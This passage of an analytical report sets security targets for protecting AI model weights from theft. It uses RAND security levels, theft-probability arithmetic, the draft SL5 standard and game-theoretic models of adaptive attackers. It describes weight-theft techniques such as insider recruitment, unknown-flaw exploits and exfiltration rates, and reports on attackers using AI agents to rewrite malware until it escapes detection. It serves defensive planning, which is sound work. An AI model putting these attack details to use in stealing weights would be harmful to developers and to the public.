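A conditional requirement has a serious fault of its own, because it sets how strong the defences must be without limiting the harm. The developer in the last row meets all three of its original targets and still has a one-in-three chance of losing its model each year. The conditional form also doesn't explain why the OC4 target should be 0.82% rather than 5%. Justifying any target requires at least a rough estimate of how often such attacks happen.

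It is better to derive the targets from an annual limit but state each one as the probability that an attempted operation succeeds. The board keeps the 4% annual ceiling, and the security team works to 0.14%, 0.82% and 10.2% per operation. If new intelligence suggests four OC4 operations a year instead of two, the OC4 target halves from 0.82% to 0.41%. If the estimated number of operations falls, the targets stay the same unless the board agrees to relax them, because several years without a detected attack might mean only that nobody noticed the attacks.

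## Choosing a security level and the measures it requires

The targets of 0.14% for OC3, 0.82% for OC4 and 10.2% for OC5 specify how well the invented developer's defences must work, but not what its security team should build. The team can use RAND's security levels to decide, because each level comes with a list of measures. The developer estimates how often each class of attacker would succeed at each level, then chooses the lowest level that meets every target. The figures below are the same illustrative ones as before.

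| Level | OC3 success (target 0.14%) | OC4 success (target 0.82%) | OC5 success (target 10.2%) | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2% | 15% | 60% | None |
| SL4 | 0.5% | 3% | 35% | None |
| SL5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | All three |

The developer needs SL5, even if its main concern is OC4. SL4, the level meant to stop OC4, would let through more than three times as many OC4 operations as the developer can tolerate.

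This choice depends on the nine percentages in the table, which are the developer's own estimates and not RAND's.

### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or techniques that could help someone steal weights. RAND included a technique if there was evidence that attackers had used it, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

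The experts then scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts commented on draft scores and later debated them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the techniques, and the final scores are a rough consensus rather than a calculated average. The next table gives some of these scores.

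| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

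RAND first assigned measures against each technique to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that technique. Bribery first scores above 1 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3, which requires a programme for detecting insider threats. Eight techniques, including planting employees, first score above 1 for OC4, so measures against them start at SL4. Military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, because some measures depend on others and a secure system needs several layers in case one fails.

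The cut-off at 1 is too lenient for a developer with strict targets. A technique with a 20% chance of working for a criminal syndicate still scores 1, so the rule alone would not require SL3 to address it. The invented developer can let only one OC3 operation in 735 succeed, so it should also check the techniques that the rule leaves out.

### Why the scores do not give a theft probability

The scores stand for percentages, but each covers a single step, so combining them into the chance of a theft requires knowing how the steps fit together. Suppose three techniques each score 4, or 60–80%. If the attacker needs all three, the chance of success is 22–51%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is 94–99%. An analyst can't tell from the scores which case applies, and both calculations assume that the steps are independent.

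RAND's scores also assume that the target company is at about SL1 and has a particular extra defence only where the attack technique was designed to defeat it. A developer at SL4 has dozens of further protections, so the scores would greatly overstate many of its risks.

Combined scores can describe an attacker who doesn't exist, because each score represents the member of the class who is best at that technique. In OC3, a disgruntled researcher may be best at misusing legitimate access, while a criminal gang may be best at finding unknown software flaws. Multiplying their scores assumes one attacker with both advantages. The definition isn't entirely consistent either, since the note under the table describes an "arbitrary actor" from the class, who would presumably do worse than the best one.

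The scores are more useful for finding gaps. OC5 attackers score 5 for 20 of the 38 techniques, including all five that rely on recruiting, pressuring or placing people. Better software alone is therefore not enough to resist these attackers.

### Numerical readings of "likely"

In RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4, "likely" may mean at least 80%, judging by its feasibility scores, where techniques that score 1 are described as "likely infeasible". But those scores rate a single technique used against a weakly defended company, and a full operation can try many techniques.

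Under an informal interpretation of SL5, a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights over two years. This is more useful than "likely" alone because it specifies an attacker and a period. If the operation lasts the full two years, its attack-success probability is 10–20%. The invented developer's OC5 target is 10.2%, so SL5 would meet it at the low end of that range, but the high end is about twice the target. These figures cover only one operation. If two states each mounted one independently, the chance of at least one theft would be 19–36%.

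The next table applies several readings to SL4, assuming two OC4 operations a year.

| Meaning of "likely thwart" | Operations that succeed | Chance of an OC4 theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Up to 50% | Up to 63% |
| "Likely" as American intelligence analysts use it, 55–80% | 20–45% | 33–59% |
| The informal reading of SL5, 80–90% | 10–20% | 18–33% |
| The invented developer's estimate for SL4 | 3% | 5.8% |
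| The invented developer's target | 0.82% | 1.6% |

No ordinary meaning of "likely" comes close to meeting the target. A system that stopped 90% of OC4 operations would easily meet RAND's definition of SL4, but it would let through 12 times as many as the developer can accept. The developer's own estimate of 3% is much more optimistic than any of these readings, so the developer needs evidence for it beyond the SL4 label.

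Experts would struggle to agree on that evidence. RAND found that they largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that consulted only one of these groups would see no point in building SL5, either because SL3 seemed sufficient or because SL5 seemed futile.

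A developer should therefore state its own estimate beside the level, for example "SL4, which we estimate would let through 3% of OC4 operations", so that anyone who disagrees can challenge the 3%.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

An SL5 system needs everything in the table below as well as the measures for SL1 and SL2. The table includes only a few of the measures that RAND lists.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
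|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Authorised staff use a software interface that makes copying difficult | Specialised hardware handles every outside connection, and hardware limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network holds all weights not in production use |
| Computers | Dedicated devices store the weights | Confidential computing protects weights in use, where available | Engineers mathematically verify key hardware and add defences against leaking signals |
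| People | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests for employees, and vetting of investors | Supervised access for everyone |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each step up adds measures and also changes the principle behind them. At SL3, the developer assumes that an attacker may already be inside, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4, it stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. At SL5, it puts security ahead of keeping the service running. For example, an engineer is not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose a broken production system.

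The number of layers allows a rough check of the targets. If SL5's eight layers were equally strong and failed independently, each would need to stop only 25% of the OC5 operations that reached it to meet the 10.2% target. Under the same assumptions, each of SL4's four layers would need to stop 70% of the OC4 operations that reached it to meet the 0.82% target. These rates are modest only if the layers share no weaknesses, and RAND expects state attackers to have large numbers of unknown software flaws.

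The limit on how fast data can leave the system is one of the most disputed measures. If hardware caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 231 days, while the system could still send customers roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. The size of the service may explain part of the disagreement. A developer that sends out a million tokens a second needs a limit of at least four megabytes a second, and a thief who could use the whole connection would then need less than six days to copy the same model.

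Experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease this conflict by letting researchers do much of their work on a model without being able to copy it.

Some measures for the higher levels are still under development. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. In 2024, RAND considered it promising but not ready for production. Two years later, the experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the most important areas for further work on AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. A developer that chooses SL4 or SL5 is therefore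 committing to some engineering research as well as buying equipment.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's list for SL5 is only a starting point. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force (2026), sets out more detailed requirements. The Task Force is a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from leading AI developers. The draft adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and trained staff, so a developer could meet all its requirements and still fall short of SL5.

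The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers work and AI models run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain the systems that handle the weights directly. Only code that has passed tests and has a valid digital signature can run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and try out code interactively there. Each enclave occupies a single building, and physical limits on bandwidth prevent anyone from copying the weights out quickly even if other defences fail.

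These rules could seriously restrict how a developer trains its models. Companies increasingly want to spread training over several sites, but they would have to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make multi-site training infeasible. They also don't know whether encrypted long-distance connections can withstand attacks by the most capable states, and they ask for evidence that might justify a looser rule.

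The draft would also require two authorised employees to be present whenever anyone is in the areas that handle protected information, and an escort for staff without the highest internal clearance. It describes its vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but leaves open whether such vetting can stop a state from recruiting employees. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, explained that companies can't simply copy government practice because official clearances take too long, many key engineers are foreign citizens, and extreme separation of information would slow research too much.

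Hardware is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect their memory even from an attacker who controls the rest of the computer. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not design their products to resist physical attack. Developers have to press for changes years before they need the chips.

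### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that the necessary research and development would take perhaps five years. This is now partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for data centers that run trained models, and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction.

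The design suits fewer uses than most developers want. It limits connectivity and physical access and keeps the software fixed, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also protects models only after training. A developer that trained a model at SL3 and then moved it into such a building would have exposed the weights throughout training, and could not tell whether someone had copied them.

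A complete SL5 system would take longer. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, expects in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI systems have automated much of AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the necessary technology, with full-scale secure data centres to follow once prototypes succeed. It estimates that the data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

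That estimate is hard for a developer to use because it covers several government-owned facilities and doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the buildings and chips that any large data centre needs. A developer would have to price the additional measures itself before deciding whether they are worth buying.

The delay matters more for the invented developer because its model will be worth stealing for only two years. If it starts building SL5 when it finishes training, the defences may not be ready until the model has lost most of its value. The Task Force hopes that developers who prepare in advance could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. But even six months at SL4 would give the invented developer a 7.0% chance of theft, more than the 4% it allows for a whole year, so it would have to finish the upgrade before the valuable weights existed.

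RAND generally advises organisations to get the measures for one level working well before they invest in the next. But it says those that need to rise several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest. This exception probably applies to any company that needs SL5 soon, since Mehta relays assessments that place two of the leading developers no higher than SL3.

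### Target levels in industrial security

Operators of factories and power stations already choose security levels in a similar way. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, has four levels. The first protects against accidental or casual misuse, and the second against deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and little motivation. The third protects against attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and the fourth against attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. None of these levels specifies the probability that an attack will succeed either.

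The numbers on the two scales don't match. The fourth industrial level is the highest, so it has to cover everything that RAND divides between OC4 and OC5. Certification to "SL4" under the industrial standard therefore does not mean that equipment meets RAND's SL4.

Unlike RAND's scale, the industrial standard has separate names for the level an operator needs (the target level), the level a product could provide if properly configured (the capability level), and the level a working system provides (the achieved level). An excellent lock has a high capability level, but the door's achieved level is low if staff prop it open. AI developers would benefit from the same vocabulary, because "we are an SL4 company" might mean that the company has chosen SL4 as its target, bought equipment suitable for it, or shown that its defences meet it.

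Operators also divide a plant into zones and set a target level for each, so the office network need not be as secure as the system that controls a reactor. AI developers can likewise set different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who identified 44 ways to steal research ideas, suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Their levels are descriptive, so each organisation chooses which ones to aim for.

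Separate levels work only if the weaker zone doesn't give attackers a way into the stronger one. An attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop in the weaker zone may be able to use that researcher's access to the stronger one. The developer therefore has to include operations that begin in the office network and end at the weights when it calculates whether it meets the 0.82% target.

### Checklists and targets

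Critics of security levels argue that they reward companies for completing a checklist. A team that has implemented 95% of the SL4 measures will report that it has nearly reached SL4, even if the missing 5% leave an easy way in. Suppose that one in 20 OC4 operations finds a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights, and that 80% of those succeed in stealing it. That copy alone gives OC4 attackers a 4% success rate, nearly five times the invented developer's target. RAND also warns that spending more on one kind of defence does not compensate for a gap in another.

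Checklists can also lead developers to adopt weak substitutes. A developer that finds an isolated network too inconvenient may allow a few exceptions for remote maintenance and still record the requirement as met. RAND acknowledges that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs, and says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

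RAND argues that organisations left to set their own security targets and decide how to meet them can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. This may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but outsiders have a stake in how well it guards a dangerous model. If two developers both claim that only 0.8% of OC4 operations would succeed against them, one may have tested its defences for a year while the other has made a hopeful guess. Outsiders can't compare the claims without seeing the evidence, most of which is secret. They can more easily find out whether each developer keeps its weights on an isolated network.

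This reply is a convincing argument for having levels, but it doesn't show that reaching a level is enough. A regulator that required only SL4 would accept the invented developer's 13.5% annual chance of theft. If it required only a probability, it would have to trust the developer's arithmetic. The two approaches work better together. The targets determine the level, and the level supplies a list of measures that outsiders can check. A developer could still replace a measure on the list if it showed that the substitute kept every success probability within its target.

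Common standards would make such comparisons easier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven standard until a dedicated one exists, as the SL5 draft does. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard", so work has also begun at a level that more developers could reach soon.

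### Targets that no level meets

A developer can choose the lowest sufficient level only if one exists. The invented developer meets its OC5 target by only 0.2 percentage points, and a small change in its other assumptions would remove that margin. Doubling the estimated chance of the worst loss, for example, would cut the theft ceiling to 2%. If each class of attacker kept the same share of that ceiling, the targets would be 0.07% for OC3, 0.40% for OC4 and 5.1% for OC5. SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, would miss all three.

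In that situation, the developer should record the targets as unmet and state the size of each gap. Reporting "SL5" would be true but would hide that the best available level is not good enough. The gaps also show what kind of help to look for. SL5 would let through about 25% more OC4 operations than the stricter target allows, and the developer might close that gap with a few additional measures. It would let through almost twice as many OC5 operations as allowed, and a private company would probably need its government's help to halve that number.

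## Adjusting requirements for attackers who adapt to the defences

Attackers can study a developer's defences and then change their route, wait for a better moment, attack another company or give up. Improving security therefore also changes the figures the developer used to plan the improvement. The hypothetical developer's targets don't account for this, because they assume that it will face the same number of operations a year at SL3 as at SL5.

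### The dispute over terrorism models

American risk analysts argued about this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many used a formula much like the nuclear one, multiplying the probability of each possible attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) objects that the first two numbers depend on what the attackers know. In one of its examples, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He carries out the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely don't happen.

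Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker may wait until an operation has a good enough chance of success. A patient attacker therefore succeeds more often than an impatient one against the same defences. Someone who wants to steal model weights could similarly wait for a new flaw in the developer's software.

Waiting also makes the formula unreliable. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) cites a 2008 paper by Cox showing that correlations between the formula's three terms can reverse the ranking of risks. Suppose attackers try route A on half of all days and the route is open on half of all days. The formula gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on any day. If the attackers can tell when the route is open and strike only then, the true chance is 50%. A route B with a 60% chance of attack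 and a 60% chance of success would score 36%, so the formula would rank it above A even though it is the smaller risk.

Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invented the following record of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
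| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, and type A looks more dangerous in the first row only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

The US National Research Council made a similar criticism in its 2008 report *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The department had estimated the risk from 28 biological agents, using experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions. The council's committee thought the probability of each decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the assessment until the department had corrected it. The committee also wanted the department to stop calculating the risk of repeated attacks, because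 it believed every assumption would change after the first attack. The same objection applies to assuming a steady yearly rate of theft attempts.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded by polling seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods were useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add different methods without abandoning probabilities. This is modest support, since the department was itself under criticism and the experts may not have known the assessment in dispute. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who reported the results, also argued that analysts can estimate the probability of attack given the current defences, then reassess it whenever the defences change. They added that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. Few people could say how likely a radiological attack is in the next ten years, but many would call it more likely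 than a nuclear one.

Ezell later argued that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack. When Ezell also dismissed their cases as toy examples, they answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice.

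Reassessing the probabilities after each change is a reasonable way to report current risk. It is less useful to a developer choosing between defences it has not yet built, because the developer has to predict how attackers would respond to each. The developer can still use probabilities, but it needs a different set for each security posture.

### Two routes to the weights

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can break in through the network, which succeeds 30% of the time, or recruit an insider, which succeeds 20% of the time. In the past, 80% of attackers chose the network and 20% chose recruitment. Their average success rate was:

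0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

The developer then hardens the network so that only 5% of intrusions succeed. If attackers keep to their old habits, the average falls to:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

But attackers who notice the upgrade will recruit insiders instead. An attacker who always picks the best route had a 30% chance of stealing the model before the upgrade and has a 20% chance after it. The upgrade has therefore removed ten percentage points of risk rather than the 20 the developer expected, and the remaining risk is two and a half times the developer's estimate.

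Cutting the network route's success rate from 20% to 5% didn't reduce this attacker's chance of success, because recruiting an insider still worked 20% of the time. If halving the success rate of either route costs $100 million a year, the developer spent about $258 million to get the network route from 30% to 5%. For the same money, it could have reduced both routes to 10%, spending about $158 million on the network and $100 million on protection against insiders. The attacker's best chance would then have been 10% instead of 20%.

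In general, the developer does best when all the routes it spends money on are equally hard, because this attacker's chance of success equals the highest chance on any route. If one route is easier than the rest, the developer can lower that maximum by moving money to it from a harder route. It can ignore any route that is already harder than these without extra spending. Costs affect how low the common level can go, but not the rule. If halving the chance of success on the insider route cost $400 million, the same budget would bring both routes to about 15%.

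Attackers also consider cost as well as their chance of success. If recruiting an insider costs $50 million more than a network attack and the weights are worth $5 billion to the thief, the developer could let recruitment have a chance of success one percentage point higher, because the extra cost offsets that advantage. An attacker with enough resources may also try both routes. If the routes are independent, the chance of theft is 24% when the network attack has a 5% chance of success and recruitment has a 20% chance, but 19% when both have a 10% chance.

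The defender may not know which route will look best to the attacker. Brown and Cox describe an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for each. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Dividing the effort then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B, even though B is more likely to succeed. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss across everything the attacker might know.

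Stronger defences at one company can also send attackers to another. The first company benefits, but the public gains little if the other company's model is equally dangerous. A regulator should not count such a diversion as a reduction in risk.

### Calculating the attacker's response

Defenders can use game theory to calculate how an attacker will respond. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the security version, in which a defender divides limited resources among several targets. The attacker observes how they are protected and picks one.

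The first step is to specify the players' payoffs. Suppose one site stores a new model worth $3 billion to a thief and another stores an older model worth $1 billion. The developer's only security team can watch one site each night. The thief gains nothing at a watched site and always succeeds at an unwatched one.

The next step is to find the thief's best response to each policy the developer might adopt.

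| Team's policy | Thief's expected gain at the new model's site | Thief's expected gain at the older model's site | Thief's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the new model | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Toss a coin each night | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Watch the new model with 75% probability | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |

Finally, the developer chooses the policy that minimises the thief's highest expected gain. If the team watches the new model with probability c, the thief expects to gain $3 billion × (1 − c) from the new model and $1 billion × c from the other site. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at c = 0.75, so the rule about equalising routes also applies to targets.

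The team has to choose its site at random each night. If it watched the older model every fourth night, the thief could learn the schedule and take the new model on that night. It does no harm if the thief knows the 75% figure, because the calculation already assumes he does. A developer can therefore publish how often it inspects something without revealing when.

Committing openly can even help the leader, because the follower changes its reply. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the leader earns 3 points if both players choose at the same time, 4 if it commits to a move that would otherwise be worse, and 4.5 if it commits to choosing between its two moves at random.

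### Patrols in the Port of Boston

The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a scheduling system based on these games, in Boston in April 2011. Risk analysts assigned values to the port's targets according to the economic damage and loss of life an attack might cause. The system combines these values with the probability that a patrol would stop an attack. If a patrol has a 50% chance of stopping an attack, and the Coast Guard gains 150 points for success and loses 50 for failure, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50. After calculating this for the possible patrols and targets, the software finds the best mix of patrols and draws the schedule from it at random.

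The system models attackers using quantal response, which assumes that people usually choose the better options but sometimes make mistakes, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In simulations, this approach worked better than assuming perfect rationality when patrols did not go exactly to plan.

The US Coast Guard could not measure success by counting terrorist attacks, so it compared patrol records from before and after the change. Before the change, crews patrolled much less on one day of the week and did not visit the most valuable targets consistently. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and the Coast Guard reported more patrols at those targets. A team playing the part of terrorists also judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Crews reported more illicit activity, although the Coast Guard had added no resources.

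The crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software. The mock attackers worked for the Coast Guard, and they judged deterrence rather than measuring it. The records are good evidence that patrols became less predictable, but much weaker evidence that an attack would be less likely to succeed. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues later used a better design in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (2014), which reports some of the first controlled field experiments on security games, carried out on Los Angeles Metro trains.

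### When an attacker gives up

Security games usually assume that someone will attack. A simple model of deterrence instead supposes that an attacker tries only when:

success probability × value of the weights > cost of the operation

Dividing the cost by the value gives the success probability below which the attacker stops. The values and costs in this table are illustrative.

| Cost of the operation | A thief who values the weights at $5 billion stops below | A state that values them at $50 billion stops below |
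|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4% | 0.4% |
| $50 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The 4% in the first row is the chance that one operation succeeds, and equals the invented developer's annual theft ceiling only by coincidence.

On these figures, SL5 would not deter the most capable attackers. The developer estimates that an OC5 operation, which costs $200 million, would succeed 10% of the time. An attempt would therefore be worth $500 million on average to the thief and $5 billion to the state, so both would attack. SL5 would not deter an OC4 operation either, because an attempt with a $10 million budget and a 0.5% chance of success would still be worth $25 million on average to the thief. Building SL5 therefore gives the developer no reason to lower its forecast of attacks.

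The threat of punishment can deter theft by raising its expected cost. A 20% chance of penalties worth $1 billion doubles the expected cost of a $200 million operation, so the thief gives up if the chance of success is below 8%, instead of 4%. The threat probably works better against a company or a criminal than against a state that can protect its own hackers.

The value of the weights is harder to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a rival could train an equivalent model for $500 million and didn't mind waiting, it would pay no more than that for stolen weights, and a $200 million operation would need at least a 40% chance of success to be worthwhile. Values of $5 billion or $50 billion make sense only if the thief cares about lead time or cannot train such a model at all. *Strategic Insights from Simulation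 Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all its role-playing games. Players face no real sanctions, so this is only weak evidence about how states would behave.

A sharp threshold also misses the benefit of defences that are not strong enough to deter. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race in which an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw. The defender can spend money on finding flaws first or on repairing the system after an attack. The attacker gives up when:

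discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's benefit per unit of time × search productivity ÷ search cost

If the left side is a quarter of the right, the attacker wins half of the races. If it is 81% of the right, the attacker wins one in ten. Majumdar and Chavan also show that full deterrence can cost more than the losses it would prevent, in which case the defender should stop short of it.

In the model, the attacker benefits only until the defender repairs the flaw. This fits attacks that hijack an AI assistant, but someone who steals model weights still has them after the repair. A developer can use the general result that partial protection helps, but should not count repair after a theft as a deterrent.

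Attackers may also respond by spending more. Majumdar and Chavan find that an attacker may at first search harder as the defender improves, although the chance of compromise does not rise. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a similar effect when both sides invest in AI. The more a company relies on AI for defence, the more an attacker gains from AI that can weaken that defence.

### Uncertain aims and hidden intruders

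A developer rarely knows whether its attacker is a thief or a state. Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, accounts for this uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs. The analyst works out what each possible attacker would do, then weights the results by those probabilities.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a potential attacker values the weights at $5 billion and a 30% chance that the value is $50 billion. An operation costs $200 million in both cases. If operations succeed 5% of the time, the attacker would try at either valuation, and the chance of theft is 5%. If the developer reduces the success rate to 2%, the attacker would try only at the higher valuation, and the chance of theft is 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%. Below a 0.4% success rate, the attacker would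 not try at either valuation. The analysis now produces the probability of attack rather than taking it as an input, as the National Research Council recommended.

The method still depends on the 70% and 30%, which are guesses about people who hide their intentions. The attacker may also be guessing what the developer believes about the attacker, so the analyst has to decide how many steps of this reasoning to follow. In practice, analysts stop after one or two. Unlike a single attack rate, the method lets critics see which belief produced the answer.

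FlipIt, a game devised by the computer scientists Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest, models attacks that nobody notices. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as an administrator's account. Either can take control at any time, but neither can see who has it until they move. Each player's score is the share of time it is in control minus a penalty for its moves.

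Suppose an attacker breaks into the account every 60 days and the developer resets it every 30 days, without either knowing the other's timing. Each break-in lasts 15 days on average, so the attacker has control a quarter of the time. Resetting every ten days cuts the average break-in to five days and the attacker's share to about 8%. If five days of access are worth less than a break-in costs, the attacker should stop.

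Although FlipIt models control of the account well, it is a poor model of weight theft because resetting a password doesn't retrieve a stolen copy. In the earlier example, copying the weights takes 56 hours. Resetting the password every ten days would leave plenty of time for that, while resetting it every two days would interrupt each copy before it finished. Two-day resets would still fail if the thief could return later and resume copying.

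### Games about model theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) contains the published game closest to weight theft. An adversary controls the server that runs the model and tries to send the weights to an accomplice outside. The defender is helped by the size of the weights and the predictable type of data that a language model sends out, but the enormous number of legitimate requests gives the attacker many places to hide stolen data. The game tests whether a defence works under stated conditions and excludes other routes, such as a developer's laptop or theft of the storage device. It also leaves out the attacker's costs and the value of the weights, so it can't be used to predict how often anyone would try.

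*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI developer as a third player, who decides how to release a new model that attackers and defenders can then both use. The game is about cybersecurity in general, but release decisions also complicate any theft estimate, because a released model can change the abilities of the people who might steal the next one.

### What a developer can use without knowing the payoffs

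All these games need information that developers mostly lack: how much attackers value the weights, what an operation costs them, and what they know about the defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers do not have governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Kim and colleagues consider it difficult to learn how attackers behave from limited data, even for attacks on AI models that researchers can observe. An exact equilibrium based on such inputs would seem more accurate than it is.

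Whether the weights are worth $5 billion or $50 billion, it is wasteful to lower one route's risk to 5% while a similar route stays at 20%, and a predictable inspection schedule helps the thief. But the size of the deterrent effect changes tenfold between those two values. The invented developer therefore still judges each target by the weakest route, and doesn't lower its attempt rates to account for deterrence unless it has specific evidence of it.

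### Why the inputs expire

AI is quickly making attackers more capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against multiple victims. According to Anthropic, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

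One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite and rebuild it until it escaped detection. In a separate criminal case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These cases show that some attackers can already adapt too quickly for a yearly security review to keep up, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of what a typical attack looks like.

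RAND classifies operations rather than the people behind them, so an attack by a lone criminal using AI agents may now count as OC3. The number of operations in each class and their chance of success will both change. If ten times as many groups could mount OC3 operations against the invented developer, its annual theft probability at SL5 would rise from 3.25% to 5.8%. If the number of groups stayed the same but OC3 attackers succeeded as often as OC4 attackers do now, the probability would rise to 4.4%. Either change alone would take the developer above its 4% ceiling, even if its defences were no weaker.

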